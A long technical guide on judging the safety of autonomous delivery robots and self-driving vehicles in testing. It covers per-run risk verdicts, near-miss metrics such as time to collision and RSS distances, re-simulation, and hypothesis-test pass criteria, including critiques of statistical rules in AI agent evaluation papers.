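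For the delivery robot, one assessor should be able to change a verdict to unacceptable risk. Changing it back should require a written reason and the agreement of two people who do not work for the manufacturer, and the original verdict should stay on file. This makes mistakes against the manufacturer harder to correct than mistakes in its favour, which seems fair to the pedestrians, who did not choose to take part.

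The reviewers must also check some runs that the program did not flag, ideally beginning with those closest to the limit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs involved unacceptable risk. The program finds 15 of them, misses five and raises five false alarms, so it reports the correct total of 20 only because its errors cancel out. Reviewers who check only the flagged runs remove the false alarms but don't find the missed runs, so they report 15.

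### Why one weighted score misleads

A manager who has to compare two robots may prefer a single score, but a weighted score lets deliveries offset danger, even when safety has the larger weight. Suppose the share of runs without unacceptable risk counts for 70% of the score and the share of parcels delivered on time counts for 30%. One dangerous run then lowers the score by as much as two and a third on-time deliveries raise it, so three extra deliveries more than make up for driving out in front of a cyclist. A robot that endangers someone in 42% of its runs but always delivers on time would score 0.706, slightly more than the 0.700 for a robot that never leaves the depot.

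The lane-change results have the same problem. Suppose an autopilot gets one point for each safe lane change, nothing for waiting, and a penalty for each accident. With a penalty of two points, Carla scores 193 and beats Autoware, which scores zero. With a penalty of three, Carla scores minus 16 and loses, and the tests cannot show which penalty is right.

Somebody has to decide how much safety to trade for convenience, and that decision belongs in the tolerable limit rather than in an explicit exchange rate built into the score. A town makes such a trade when it allows cars to drive at 50 kilometres per hour instead of 20, accepting some additional deaths in return for shorter journeys. For the robot, the authority can set the limit before the tests, and the people who will share the pavement with it can argue about that limit. The manager is then free to choose the most punctual of the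 robots that meet it.

De Gelder and Op den Camp's points avoid this mistake because a good grade in one test cannot make up for points lost in another. Some testers add up incidents weighted by severity, a practice that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also describes. This does not trade harm against punctuality, but the total does not show how severe each incident was, since fifty points could mean fifty bumped shins or one broken leg.

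### How bad runs disappear

Suppose the delivery robot makes 200 runs, and four of them (2%) have unacceptable risk. If the manufacturer persuades the assessor that two of the four were inconclusive, those two drop out of the calculation and the rate falls to two in 198, or 1.01%. If the assessor had passed both runs, the rate would have been 1.00%. Excluding a bad run therefore helps the manufacturer almost as much as passing it, and is much easier to ask for.

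Leaving out inconclusive tests can inflate accuracy, even without any bad intent. Huo and colleagues ran each video test under four settings and called it inconclusive if the model was right under exactly two. After they changed the scoring method, the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, but its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%. Accuracy was calculated only from tests with a clear outcome, and the number of those had fallen from 470 to 442. They therefore report the share of clear outcomes next to the accuracy, and never count an inconclusive test as a pass.

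A test report on the robot should likewise give the number of inconclusive and invalid runs. It also helps if the person who decides whether the planned situation arose sees only the record of the pedestrian's movements and does not yet know how the robot behaved.

### Three runs

In these invented logs, the robot is supposed to meet a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. We assume for now that moving within half a metre of a person counts as unacceptable risk.

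| Run | Log (minutes and seconds from the start) |
|---|---|
| A, on the street | 4:50 the pedestrian steps out on cue; 4:51 the robot drives past 0.3 metres from her; 8:05 the parcel arrives |
| B, on the street | 4:40 the actor playing the pedestrian misses the cue; 4:52 the robot drives onto the road in front of a cyclist; 4:53 the cyclist brakes hard and passes 0.2 metres from the moving robot; 11:30 the parcel arrives |
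| C, in the simulator | 4:50 the pedestrian steps out on cue; 4:52 the robot stops on the pavement 1.2 metres from her; 5:10 the simulator stops sending camera images; 15:00 the supervision timer expires |

Run A gets its verdict at the first question. The robot drove too close to the pedestrian but delivered the parcel on time, so the verdict is unacceptable risk with the mission achieved.

The verdict on run B is unacceptable risk with the mission failed, because the robot drove out in front of a cyclist and the parcel was a minute and a half late. The manufacturer may argue that the run is inconclusive because the actor missed the cue, but the first question comes before the third. The tester still has to repeat the run to find out how the robot treats a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

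Run C is invalid because the simulator failed before anyone could see whether the robot would deliver the parcel, even though the robot braked well and no unacceptable-risk event occurred. If the robot's own camera had failed instead, the run would have been valid. The verdict would have been mission failed with acceptable risk, because the robot was standing on the pavement out of everyone's way. If the camera had failed twenty seconds later and left the robot in the middle of the road, the verdict would have been mission failed with unacceptable risk.

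## Judging whether one run carried unacceptable risk

The verdict on run A depended on a half-metre limit that we assumed. To defend such a limit, a tester has to measure danger in runs where nobody was hurt. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reports that General Motors popularised the study of near misses in 1968 and that engineers have invented dozens of measures since. Each estimates how close a situation came to a collision, but the measures rest on different assumptions about what would have happened next.

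### A pedestrian who stepped back

The delivery robot is slow, so a faster vehicle shows the differences better. Suppose a self-driving van is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing on a crossing 12 metres ahead. The van takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

The van travels 5 metres before it starts to brake. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes another v²/(2b), here 100/12 or 8.3 metres. The van therefore needs 13.3 metres to stop and has only 12. If the pedestrian had stood still, the van would have had 7 metres left for braking and would have hit her at √(10² − 2 × 6 × 7) = 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h.

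But she jumped back at that moment, the van drove past 1.5 metres away from her, and the parcel arrived on time.

### Distance and time

Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the vehicle and the person during the run. It requires no prediction, but it ignores speed. A 1.5-metre gap is generous for a robot at walking pace but much less so for a van at 36 km/h.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, assuming both parties keep their current speed and direction. For the van it is 12/10, or 1.2 seconds. Testers usually judge a run by its lowest value. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a generalised version of the measure and classes values between 1 and 2 seconds as a minor conflict. That label seems too mild for the van's run, in which only the pedestrian prevented a collision.

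The same time to collision can be harmless at low speed. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, 1.8 metres from a standing person, also has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. If it reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², it stops within 1.3 metres, half a metre short of the person. A vehicle can stop for a standing person only if the time to collision is at least the reaction time plus v/(2b), where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. This minimum is 1.33 seconds for the van and 0.88 seconds for the robot.

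Time to collision also misses danger to people just outside the vehicle's path. It is infinite if the predicted paths never meet, so a van that passes ten centimetres from someone's elbow at full speed may score perfectly. Westhofen and colleagues warn against relying on it at junctions, where two paths often cross but a simple prediction rarely puts both vehicles at the crossing point at once. Using the vehicles' outlines instead of single points helps. Piazzoni and colleagues add a second check, the time the vehicle would need to cover the current gap, whether or not it is heading for a collision.

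For crossing paths, engineers often use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one party leaving the shared space and the other entering it. It is calculated only from observed movements. If the pedestrian clears the van's path at once and the van drives on at the same speed, the value is 1.2 seconds, but it falls to 0.7 seconds if she hesitates for half a second. The same driving therefore appears safer when the pedestrian reacts faster.

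### Braking and safety envelopes

Required deceleration is how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. If neither party is accelerating, it equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. This formula assumes that the brakes act immediately, and for the van it gives 100/24, or 4.2 m/s². But only 7 metres remain after the reaction time, so the van needs 7.1 m/s², which is more than the 6 m/s² it can manage.

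*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses a related measure, the brake threat number, which exceeds 1 when braking can no longer prevent a collision. In its simplest form, it is the required deceleration divided by the available deceleration. The paper's pass criteria include a brake threat number below 0.8 and a time to collision above 1 second. On this simplified calculation, the van's number is 0.69 and it meets both criteria, although it could not have stopped in time.

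A safety envelope is a space around the vehicle that others should not be in. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives its minimum distance to a vehicle in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at its maximum rate a during the response time and then brakes at only b, while the front vehicle brakes at its maximum rate b_f. For a standing pedestrian, the last term is zero. If the van can accelerate at 2 m/s², it should keep at least 15.3 metres away, so at 12 metres it is 3.3 metres too close.

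The distance depends heavily on the assumptions. With comfortable braking of 4 m/s² instead of 6, it rises to 20.4 metres. For the delivery robot, with acceleration of 1 m/s², it is 1.9 metres. On a busy pavement somebody will often be closer than that, so a tester who failed every such run would hardly ever record a pass.

Under RSS, a breach creates a dangerous situation but is not always a fault. The vehicle must then make a "proper response", here braking within the response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that this should prevent a collision as long as other road users stay within a prescribed range of behaviour. That expectation does not cover anyone who behaves outside the range, such as a toddler who turns round and runs at the robot.

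### Rules with a numerical margin

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about time, such as "at every moment, the distance to a person exceeds half a metre" or "whenever a person is within three metres ahead, the speed falls below 0.5 metres per second within one second". A program can check a run's log against a rule and calculate a margin, which is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For the first rule, the margin is the minimum distance minus 0.5 metres. Run A's minimum distance was 0.3 metres, so its margin is −0.2 metres.

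When "and" joins two rules, the combined margin is the smaller of the two margins. This is misleading if one is in metres and the other in metres per second, so the tester has to put them on a common scale first. The margin also does not measure how badly somebody would have been hurt, and any weakness in the rule affects the margin too.

### Running the situation again with one change

Testers can use re-simulation to find out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped. They copy the recorded situation into a simulator, change one element and run it from there. If the pedestrian stands still, the van hits her at 4 metres per second.

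Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this method to test drives of Waymo's self-driving cars around Phoenix. Whenever the human operator took over, they simulated what the car's software would have done alone. If the car's simulated path overlapped another road user's recorded path, they replaced the recording with a model of how people brake or swerve, because a driver behind a slowing car would normally slow down too. Fewer than one takeover in a thousand led to a simulated contact. In 6.1 million miles there were 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones, so counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

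The results depend on how the simulated people behave. Schwall and colleagues used models that always react the same way, and call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) duplicated a simulated road and made the leading car brake in the copy. With default settings, the car behind never hit it, because the driver model kept very large gaps. The researchers had to include more aggressive drivers to see any contacts. Similarly, a simulated pedestrian who always jumps aside would hide the van's mistake.

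The change to the pedestrian's behavior should be something people ordinarily do, such as standing still or stopping halfway across. If the tester may put the pedestrian directly in front of the wheels at the last moment, no vehicle will ever pass. The tester should write down the change before seeing the run.

### Twenty-three runs on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real runs of the same test cases. A car running Baidu's Apollo software turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, paused and then continued. The safety rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

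The researchers first simulated 1,294 variations, of which 2% broke the rule. From these they chose seven test cases for the track: two that had failed (F), three that had passed but lay close to failures (M) and two that were robustly safe (S).

| Test case | Minimum distance in simulation (m) | Minimum distance in each track run (m) | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
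| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Six of the 23 runs broke the rule. One of them, the first run of F1, was a collision. Fremont and colleagues sorted the other five by eye into near-collisions and unsafe runs with a larger margin, because distance from the car's centre alone could not separate them. The centre is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. At the 2.5-metre limit, a pedestrian in front is therefore about 40 centimetres from the car, and one at the side is about 1.5 metres away.

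Simulation predicted the verdict correctly in 19 of the 23 runs. It was more accurate when it predicted a safe run (14 of 15 kept the rule) than an unsafe one (five of eight broke it). With only eight runs predicted unsafe, the true share that would break the rule could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and nine tenths.

Results varied widely between repeats of the same test case. In M2, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Two of the four F1 runs broke the rule, so a tester who ran it once would have been about as likely to miss the violation as to see it. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown.

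A time-to-collision limit of 1.5 seconds would have passed the run in which the car hit the dummy and failed six runs without contact. The lowest value in the collision run was 2.10 seconds, while the other six had lower values, down to 0.75. The car had braked and was inching forward when it hit the dummy, and a slow approach gives a long time to collision. The distance also never reached zero because it was measured from the car's centre.

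In these tests, Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated four track runs using their actual timings. The simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, measured by their worst deviation in place or time. With errors that large, re-simulation cannot show whether the robot passed at a distance of 0.4 or 0.6 metres.

### How well the measures predict crashes

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) considers measures such as time to collision reliable for ranking situations but not for calculating absolute risk. It argues that many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that there is no agreed threshold for danger unless the value is very low.

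*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several risk measures on recordings of human drivers. Each measure was scored by the share of safe sequences it did not flag while catching at least 90% of the dangerous ones. On the first collection of recordings, a two-dimensional time to collision scored 80% on average. On crashes from a second, larger collection, its score fell to 52%, and two other measures based on motion fell from 84% to about 45%. A good result on one set of roads and drivers is therefore weak evidence that a measure will work on another. Combining three measures, one of them learned from normal driving, raised the score on the first collection to 96%.

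Predictions for whole junctions look better. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds and estimated crashes from near misses. It used extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of very rare events from the pattern of less rare ones. With a traffic model learned from real driving, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for the actual number of crashes, although only three did when the repeated simulations were pooled. None of the predictions from a standard rule-based model fell within the interval.

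The intervals were wide, however. A junction with one crash a year had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92, so a prediction could be wrong by a factor of almost three and still count as a success. Counting the simulated crashes directly did not give usable predictions. For one junction, this method predicted 47,304 crashes a year, when the actual figure was 2.67.

Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, similarly found more crashes on roads where drivers often brake hard. The finding helps a city decide which road to repair first, but not every hard stop is dangerous. A robot that brakes hard for a child has probably done the right thing. For a single run, such measures can support the claim that the robot left too little room, but not an estimate that it had, say, a 3% chance of killing someone.

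### Setting the limit before the first run

The limit for a single run should be based on what the robot can do and what people nearby may do. The tolerable limit separately sets how many runs may exceed this single-run limit. For people ahead, a reasonable rule is that the robot must always be able to stop before reaching someone who stays put. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², it needs 1.3 metres to stop from full speed and 0.3 metres from 0.5 metres per second. The engineers should measure the reaction time and braking on the actual robot, preferably on wet leaves.

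A limit of half a metre is defensible for people beside the robot. Someone who shifts sideways at 0.6 metres per second moves 30 centimetres before the robot reacts, and the measured distance may be wrong by another 10 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 10 centimetres. A tester with a worse camera would need a larger limit.

The next step is to try the limits on recordings from earlier drives, ranging from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, and see whether they separate the two. The tester should then fix the limits and not adjust them to the campaign's results. In the track tests, a limit of 2 metres would have reduced the number of unsafe runs from six to two, and the collision, at 2.06 metres, would have passed. A limit of 3 metres would have produced seven unsafe runs. The tester can report how many runs would have failed at slightly different limits, as long as the verdict uses the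 limits fixed beforehand.

### Weighing severity

Severity depends on who or what would have been hit, how fast and from which direction. Schwall and colleagues use these factors to sort contacts into four classes of likely injury, from S0 to S3. All 47 contacts they report were in the two lowest classes, S0 and S1.

A small increase in speed can make a collision much more severe. If the van had approached at 13 metres per second instead of 10, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 10 metres per second instead of 4, with more than six times the energy. Time to collision would have fallen only from 1.2 to 0.9 seconds.

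The tester should assign severity from the plausible outcome of the re-simulation, not from the robot's weight and speed alone. If a cyclist has to swerve around the robot into traffic, the near miss belongs in the highest severity class even if the cyclist and the robot were never within a metre of each other.

### When the measures disagree

The van gets different verdicts from different measures. The limits in this table are either ones already mentioned or the van's physical capabilities.

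| Measure | Value | Limit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 1.5 m | at least 0.5 m | acceptable |
| Time to collision | 1.2 s | at least 1 s | acceptable |
| Required deceleration | 4.2 m/s² | at most 6 m/s² | acceptable |
| Stopping distance, including reaction | 13.3 m | at most 12 m | unacceptable |
| RSS distance | 15.3 m | at most 12 m | unacceptable |
| Re-simulation, pedestrian stands still | hit at 4 m/s | no contact | unacceptable |

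A majority vote among the measures would be a poor way to decide, even if it were not a tie here, because several measures share assumptions and so tend to be wrong together. For example, time to collision and required deceleration both omit reaction time. Adding a third measure that also omits it would make the van look safer without any new evidence.

Whole scoring systems also give different results. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, used three existing oracles to rank 474 student-written driving programs. One pair of rankings correlated strongly, and the other two pairs only moderately.

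Testers should decide in advance which measure applies in which situation, such as stopping distance for someone ahead of the vehicle and minimum distance for someone beside it. The other measures serve as alarms. If one of them violates its limit while the main measure does not, the tester re-simulates the run and a person reviews it. The run should count as unacceptable until both steps are finished. This default produces some false alarms, but the opposite default would give the manufacturer a reason never to finish the review. Mistakes by the oracle also affect how many runs a campaign needs.

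By this procedure, the van's verdict is unacceptable risk with the mission achieved.

### When somebody else caused the danger

Suppose instead that the pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked lorry when the van was 12 metres away. The van could not have stopped, and its manufacturer will say that she caused the danger. RSS supports a version of this argument. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS assigns responsibility for a collision to the party that failed to make the proper response. Piazzoni and colleagues likewise excuse a collision that was unavoidable and not due to the vehicle's actions.

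One way to test the claim is to replay the last moments with different driving software. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts the simulation one reaction time before the failure and checks whether a modified planner could have avoided it. This can reveal mistakes in the final manoeuvre, but it would miss the mistake in the van's driving, which came earlier. At 8 metres per second instead of 10, the van would have stopped in 9.3 metres, with 2.7 to spare. The replay should therefore begin when the lorry came into view, because a careful driver would have slowed down then.

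If the vehicle were excused whenever someone else made a mistake, there would be little left to judge. Nearly all of Waymo's 47 contacts, including the eight most severe, involved an error by another road user. People step out from behind lorries, and a test case that includes this is meant to show how well the vehicle handles it.

The delivery robot should be excused only if it was travelling at a sensible speed, reacted as quickly as it is supposed to, and still could not have kept to the limit. The assessor should still record the danger. If no robot could have passed, the test case needs changing, although the run may still show how well the robot limited the harm. For example, a robot that brakes from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second before touching someone removes almost nine tenths of the impact energy. *Sharper Testing Delivers Better AV Performance*, published by Mobility Engineering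 Technology, describes a safety oracle from the British research project Project Certus that takes such harm reduction into account when a collision is physically unavoidable.

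## Stating the pass criterion as a statistical hypothesis

Suppose the delivery robot came too close to somebody in 7 of 1,000 valid runs. To decide whether that is too many, the tester needs a limit on the true probability of such an event and a rule that allows for chance in the count. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, by Myers and Saigol, proposes both. They wrote the framework for MUSICC, a British project that built a library of scenarios for approving self-driving vehicles. A program has to be able to apply every rule, because nobody could review so many runs by hand.

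### Rules that allow no violations and rules that allow a few

Myers and Saigol start from five things a self-driving vehicle should do, and use two kinds of rule to check them.

| The vehicle should | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| never cause a collision | prescriptive: no collisions as long as other road users behave reasonably |
| allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | risk-based: severity depends on the collision |
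| obey traffic rules | prescriptive if others behave reasonably, otherwise risk-based |
| leave reasonable safety margins | risk-based: always less severe than a collision |
| be considerate, for example by not confusing other drivers | risk-based |

A vehicle that breaks a prescriptive rule once fails the whole assessment. Under a risk-based rule, the tester instead assigns each run a severity level, such as the four levels from S0 (cosmetic damage) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injury), and checks how often each level occurs. A good vehicle can then still pass if it cuts a safety margin to avoid a crash, or if it cannot avoid a crash that someone else caused.

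The framework does not require the vehicle to match a reference driver in every scenario. Under such a requirement, the regulator would have to write and verify its own driving program, and manufacturers might have to imitate it.

Prescriptive rules are less strict than they look, because their strictness depends on the number of runs. A robot that breaks such a rule in one run out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation, but almost no chance of completing 100,000. A manufacturer who can choose the number of runs therefore has a reason to choose a small one.

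### From a tolerable rate to a limit per run

For the risk-based rules, the regulator first decides how often events of a given severity or worse may occur in one functional scenario, per hour of use. Myers and Saigol call this rate λ. They divide it by the exposure e, which is how often the scenario occurs per hour, to get the limit per run:

limit = λ / e

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the delivery robot from behind a parked van once every ten hours, so e is 0.1 per hour. If the authority tolerates one breach of the half-metre rule, or worse, per 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, or one run in 100. If it tolerates one life-threatening injury per 10 million hours, the limit for such injuries is one run in a million.

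The words "or worse" ensure that a robot cannot improve its result by hitting somebody. Suppose the limits for 1,000 runs are ten near misses and five light touches. The robot comes too close in 12 runs, and in three of those it also touches the person lightly. If the tester counted each run only under its most severe outcome, the robot would have nine near misses and three touches, and would be within both limits. Without the touches, it would have had 12 near misses and exceeded the near-miss limit. Under the "or worse" rule, all 12 runs count towards that limit, so the robot exceeds it in both cases.

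Dividing by exposure can make the limit too lenient when a situation is rare. If the pedestrian stepped out only once every 2,000 hours, the limit for the half-metre rule would be 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 events per run, so the robot could come too close every time and still comply. A prescriptive rule, or a fixed ceiling on the limit, would prevent this.

The limit also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided. If the manufacturer splits this one into equally common daylight and darkness versions, each has half the exposure, so the limit per run doubles. If the robot causes events at the same tolerable rate in each of 50 scenarios, its overall rate is 50 times as high. The authority should therefore fix the list of scenarios first and divide a total tolerable rate among them, although Myers and Saigol point out that risk assessments widely apply criteria to each hazard separately.

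They leave the value of λ to regulators. Their follow-up project for the UK Department for Transport, CertiCAV, extended the approach. Connected Places Catapult's *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes the resulting proposals as a thought-piece.

### Who has to prove what

The tester can start from either of two null hypotheses:

- The system is too dangerous: events occur at the limit or more often. Rejecting this shows that the system meets the limit.
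- The system is safe enough: events occur at the limit or less often. Rejecting this shows that the system exceeds the limit.

The manufacturer has to produce the evidence if the tester starts by assuming the system is too dangerous, and the authority has to produce it if the tester assumes the system is safe enough.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, start from "too dangerous". They cite the German government's ethics committee on automated driving, which considered approval justifiable only if automated systems promise to reduce harm compared with human drivers. Their test asks how likely so few events would be if the system were exactly at the limit p. For k events in n independent runs, that probability is

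P(k or fewer events) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs contain an event. If the probability is at most α, for example 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and accepts the system.

With a limit of 1% and 1,000 runs, a delivery robot exactly at the limit would average ten events. It would have four or fewer 2.9% of the time, and five or fewer 6.6% of the time. The acceptance number is therefore four, and the seven events in the opening example are too many. If the tester instead started from the hypothesis that the robot is safe enough, they would reject it only if it had at least 16 events, which happens 4.8% of the time at the limit.

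| True event probability | Chance of acceptance if the manufacturer must prove safety (0 to 4 events) | Chance of acceptance if the authority must prove danger (0 to 15 events) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 1%, exactly at the limit | 3% | 95% |
| 1.5% | under 0.1% | 57% |

Both rules use a 5% significance level. A robot with 1.5 times the tolerable event probability would usually pass if the authority had to prove danger, while one with half the tolerable probability would fail more often than not if the manufacturer had to prove safety. More runs would make both errors less likely.

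The two rules also give the manufacturer different incentives. If the robot counts as safe until proven otherwise, the manufacturer benefits from a short campaign. With only 20 runs, the authority would need at least two events to prove that the robot exceeded the 1% limit, so a robot with an event probability of 5% would pass 74% of the time. With no runs, every robot would pass. If the manufacturer has to prove safety, a safe robot's chance of acceptance generally rises with the number of runs.

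For pedestrians who have not agreed to take the risk, "too dangerous" is a better null hypothesis than "safe enough". The best argument for "safe enough" is that some risk limits are too low to demonstrate. Myers and Saigol warn that even a very safe vehicle may need an enormous number of tests, and a rule that no vehicle can satisfy would also keep out vehicles that would save lives. But that argument is about what to do with incomplete evidence, and changing the null hypothesis adds no evidence. An authority that wants to allow a limited trial anyway can say so openly, instead of reporting that the robot passed.

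Myers and Saigol suggest two other sources of evidence when serious events are too rare to measure. One is the rate of less serious events, such as eroded safety margins, on the assumption that systems with more minor accidents also tend to have more major ones. The other is a simpler checking component that enforces basic limits on the driving software and is easier to verify. The assumption about minor accidents needs its own evidence, since a robot could keep a safe distance from every pedestrian it detects and still hit someone it fails to detect.

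### Ten million runs that cannot show safety

As an example, Myers and Saigol take a scenario that occurs at least once on most journeys. They set the limit for a high-severity outcome at one in 10 million runs, based on an estimated 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving in the UK. This limit is generous because it applies to a single scenario, while the UK figure covers all driving.

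They then imagine simulating 10 million runs. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have one event on average, with the following probabilities:

| Events observed | Chance of this many or fewer | Chance of this many or more | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | undecided |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 | undecided |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.26 | undecided |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.08 | undecided |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.02 | limit exceeded |

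Completing 10 million runs without an event does not show that the vehicle meets the limit, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would do so 37% of the time. Showing that it meets the limit would take about 30 million runs without an event. A campaign of 10 million runs can therefore only end undecided or against the vehicle, and the tester should recognize this before paying for it.

The paper mistakenly gives P = 0.18 for two events, which is the probability of exactly two. The test requires the probability of two or more, which is 0.26. Both values are above 5%, so the result for two events is the same. However, the paper also gives the undecided range as zero to two events, when it is zero to three. At the limit, three or more events occur 8% of the time and exactly three occur 6% of the time, so neither calculation would reject the vehicle at the 5% level.

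The difference between the probability of "exactly" a given number of events and the probability of that number "or more" becomes much larger in campaigns with many events. If a system at the limit would have 10,000 minor events on average, the probability of exactly 10,000 is only about 0.4%, so a tester who used that probability would reject a system that had the expected number of events.

### Three campaign verdicts

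The tester can run both hypothesis tests on the same data by calculating a confidence interval for the true event probability. The campaign verdict then depends on where the limit lies:

- If the whole interval is below the limit, the runs show that the system meets it.
- If the whole interval is above the limit, the runs show that the system exceeds it.
- If the interval contains the limit, the campaign is undecided.

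To allow a 5% error in each direction, the tester needs a 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. The more familiar 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end and is therefore stricter. For 1,000 runs of the delivery robot and a limit of 1%, the exact 90% intervals give these verdicts:

| Events | 90% interval for the true event probability | Campaign verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14% to 0.91% | limit shown to be met |
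| 10 | 0.54% to 1.69% | undecided |
| 16 | 1.01% to 2.42% | limit shown to be exceeded |

Any count from 5 to 15 leaves the verdict undecided, and the robot does not go into service. The tester cannot keep adding runs until the verdict improves, because each extra look at the data adds another chance of false acceptance. The original plan has to include any rules for stopping early or continuing.

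*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) already described hypothesis testing as the main method for checking whether a simulated model satisfies a property with at least a given probability. Some recent evaluations of AI systems use simpler rules, which can look similar to a hypothesis test in a test report.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running an AI agent 10 to 50 times and comparing the observed success rate with a threshold. For safety-critical tasks, it requires success in every run. Even under this rule, an agent that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing a ten-run test and an 8% chance of passing a 50-run test.

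Under the rule in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent is approved if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests, rejected if it passes fewer than 80%, and otherwise referred to a human for approval. Referral indicates mediocre performance rather than too little evidence. An agent that passes 19 of 20 tests is approved just like one that passes 1,900 of 2,000, although the 95% interval for the true pass rate is about 76% to 99% for the first agent and 94% to 96% for the second.

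Some tests in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which evaluates an AI model that chooses between options, use an asymmetric rule. A pass requires the whole interval to be on the safe side, but a fail requires only the observed value to be on the wrong side. Under this rule, the delivery robot would fail at 11 events instead of 16. A robot exactly at the limit would have at least 11 events 42% of the time, so 11 events would not show that the robot exceeds the limit. The rule keeps the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but "undecided" describes this result better than "fail".

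### Checking AgentAssay's guarantee

*AgentAssay* applies the confidence-interval rule to an AI agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval is at or above a threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. The interval is a Wilson interval, which approximates the random variation in the count with a bell curve. For n runs with an observed success rate q, its ends are

[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

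where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The alternative is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval, which uses the binomial probabilities directly. It is usually a little wider, but its error rate never exceeds the stated one.

In *AgentAssay*'s example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. Recalculating the intervals gives the following results:

| Successful runs | Wilson 95% interval | Exact 95% interval | Verdict |
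|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% | undecided with either |
| 180 of 200 | 85.06% to 93.4% | 84.98% to 93.8% | pass with Wilson, undecided with exact |

The intervals printed in the paper differ slightly from the Wilson intervals here but lead to the same verdicts. With 180 successes, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point determines whether the agent passes or the verdict remains undecided. The agent would also pass with an exact 90% interval, because an agent with a true success rate of 85% would reach 180 or more successes only slightly more than 2.5% of the time. The tester therefore has to choose both the type of interval and the confidence level before seeing the results.

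*AgentAssay* also claims to prove that an agent below the threshold passes with a probability of at most α, here 5%. But the proof uses the exact interval, and the verdict uses the Wilson interval. The paper says only that the two have similar coverage, which is not enough for the guarantee to carry over. For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and an agent succeeds in all four of its runs. The Wilson interval then starts at 51%, so the agent passes. An agent with a true success rate of 49% would succeed in all four runs 5.8% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

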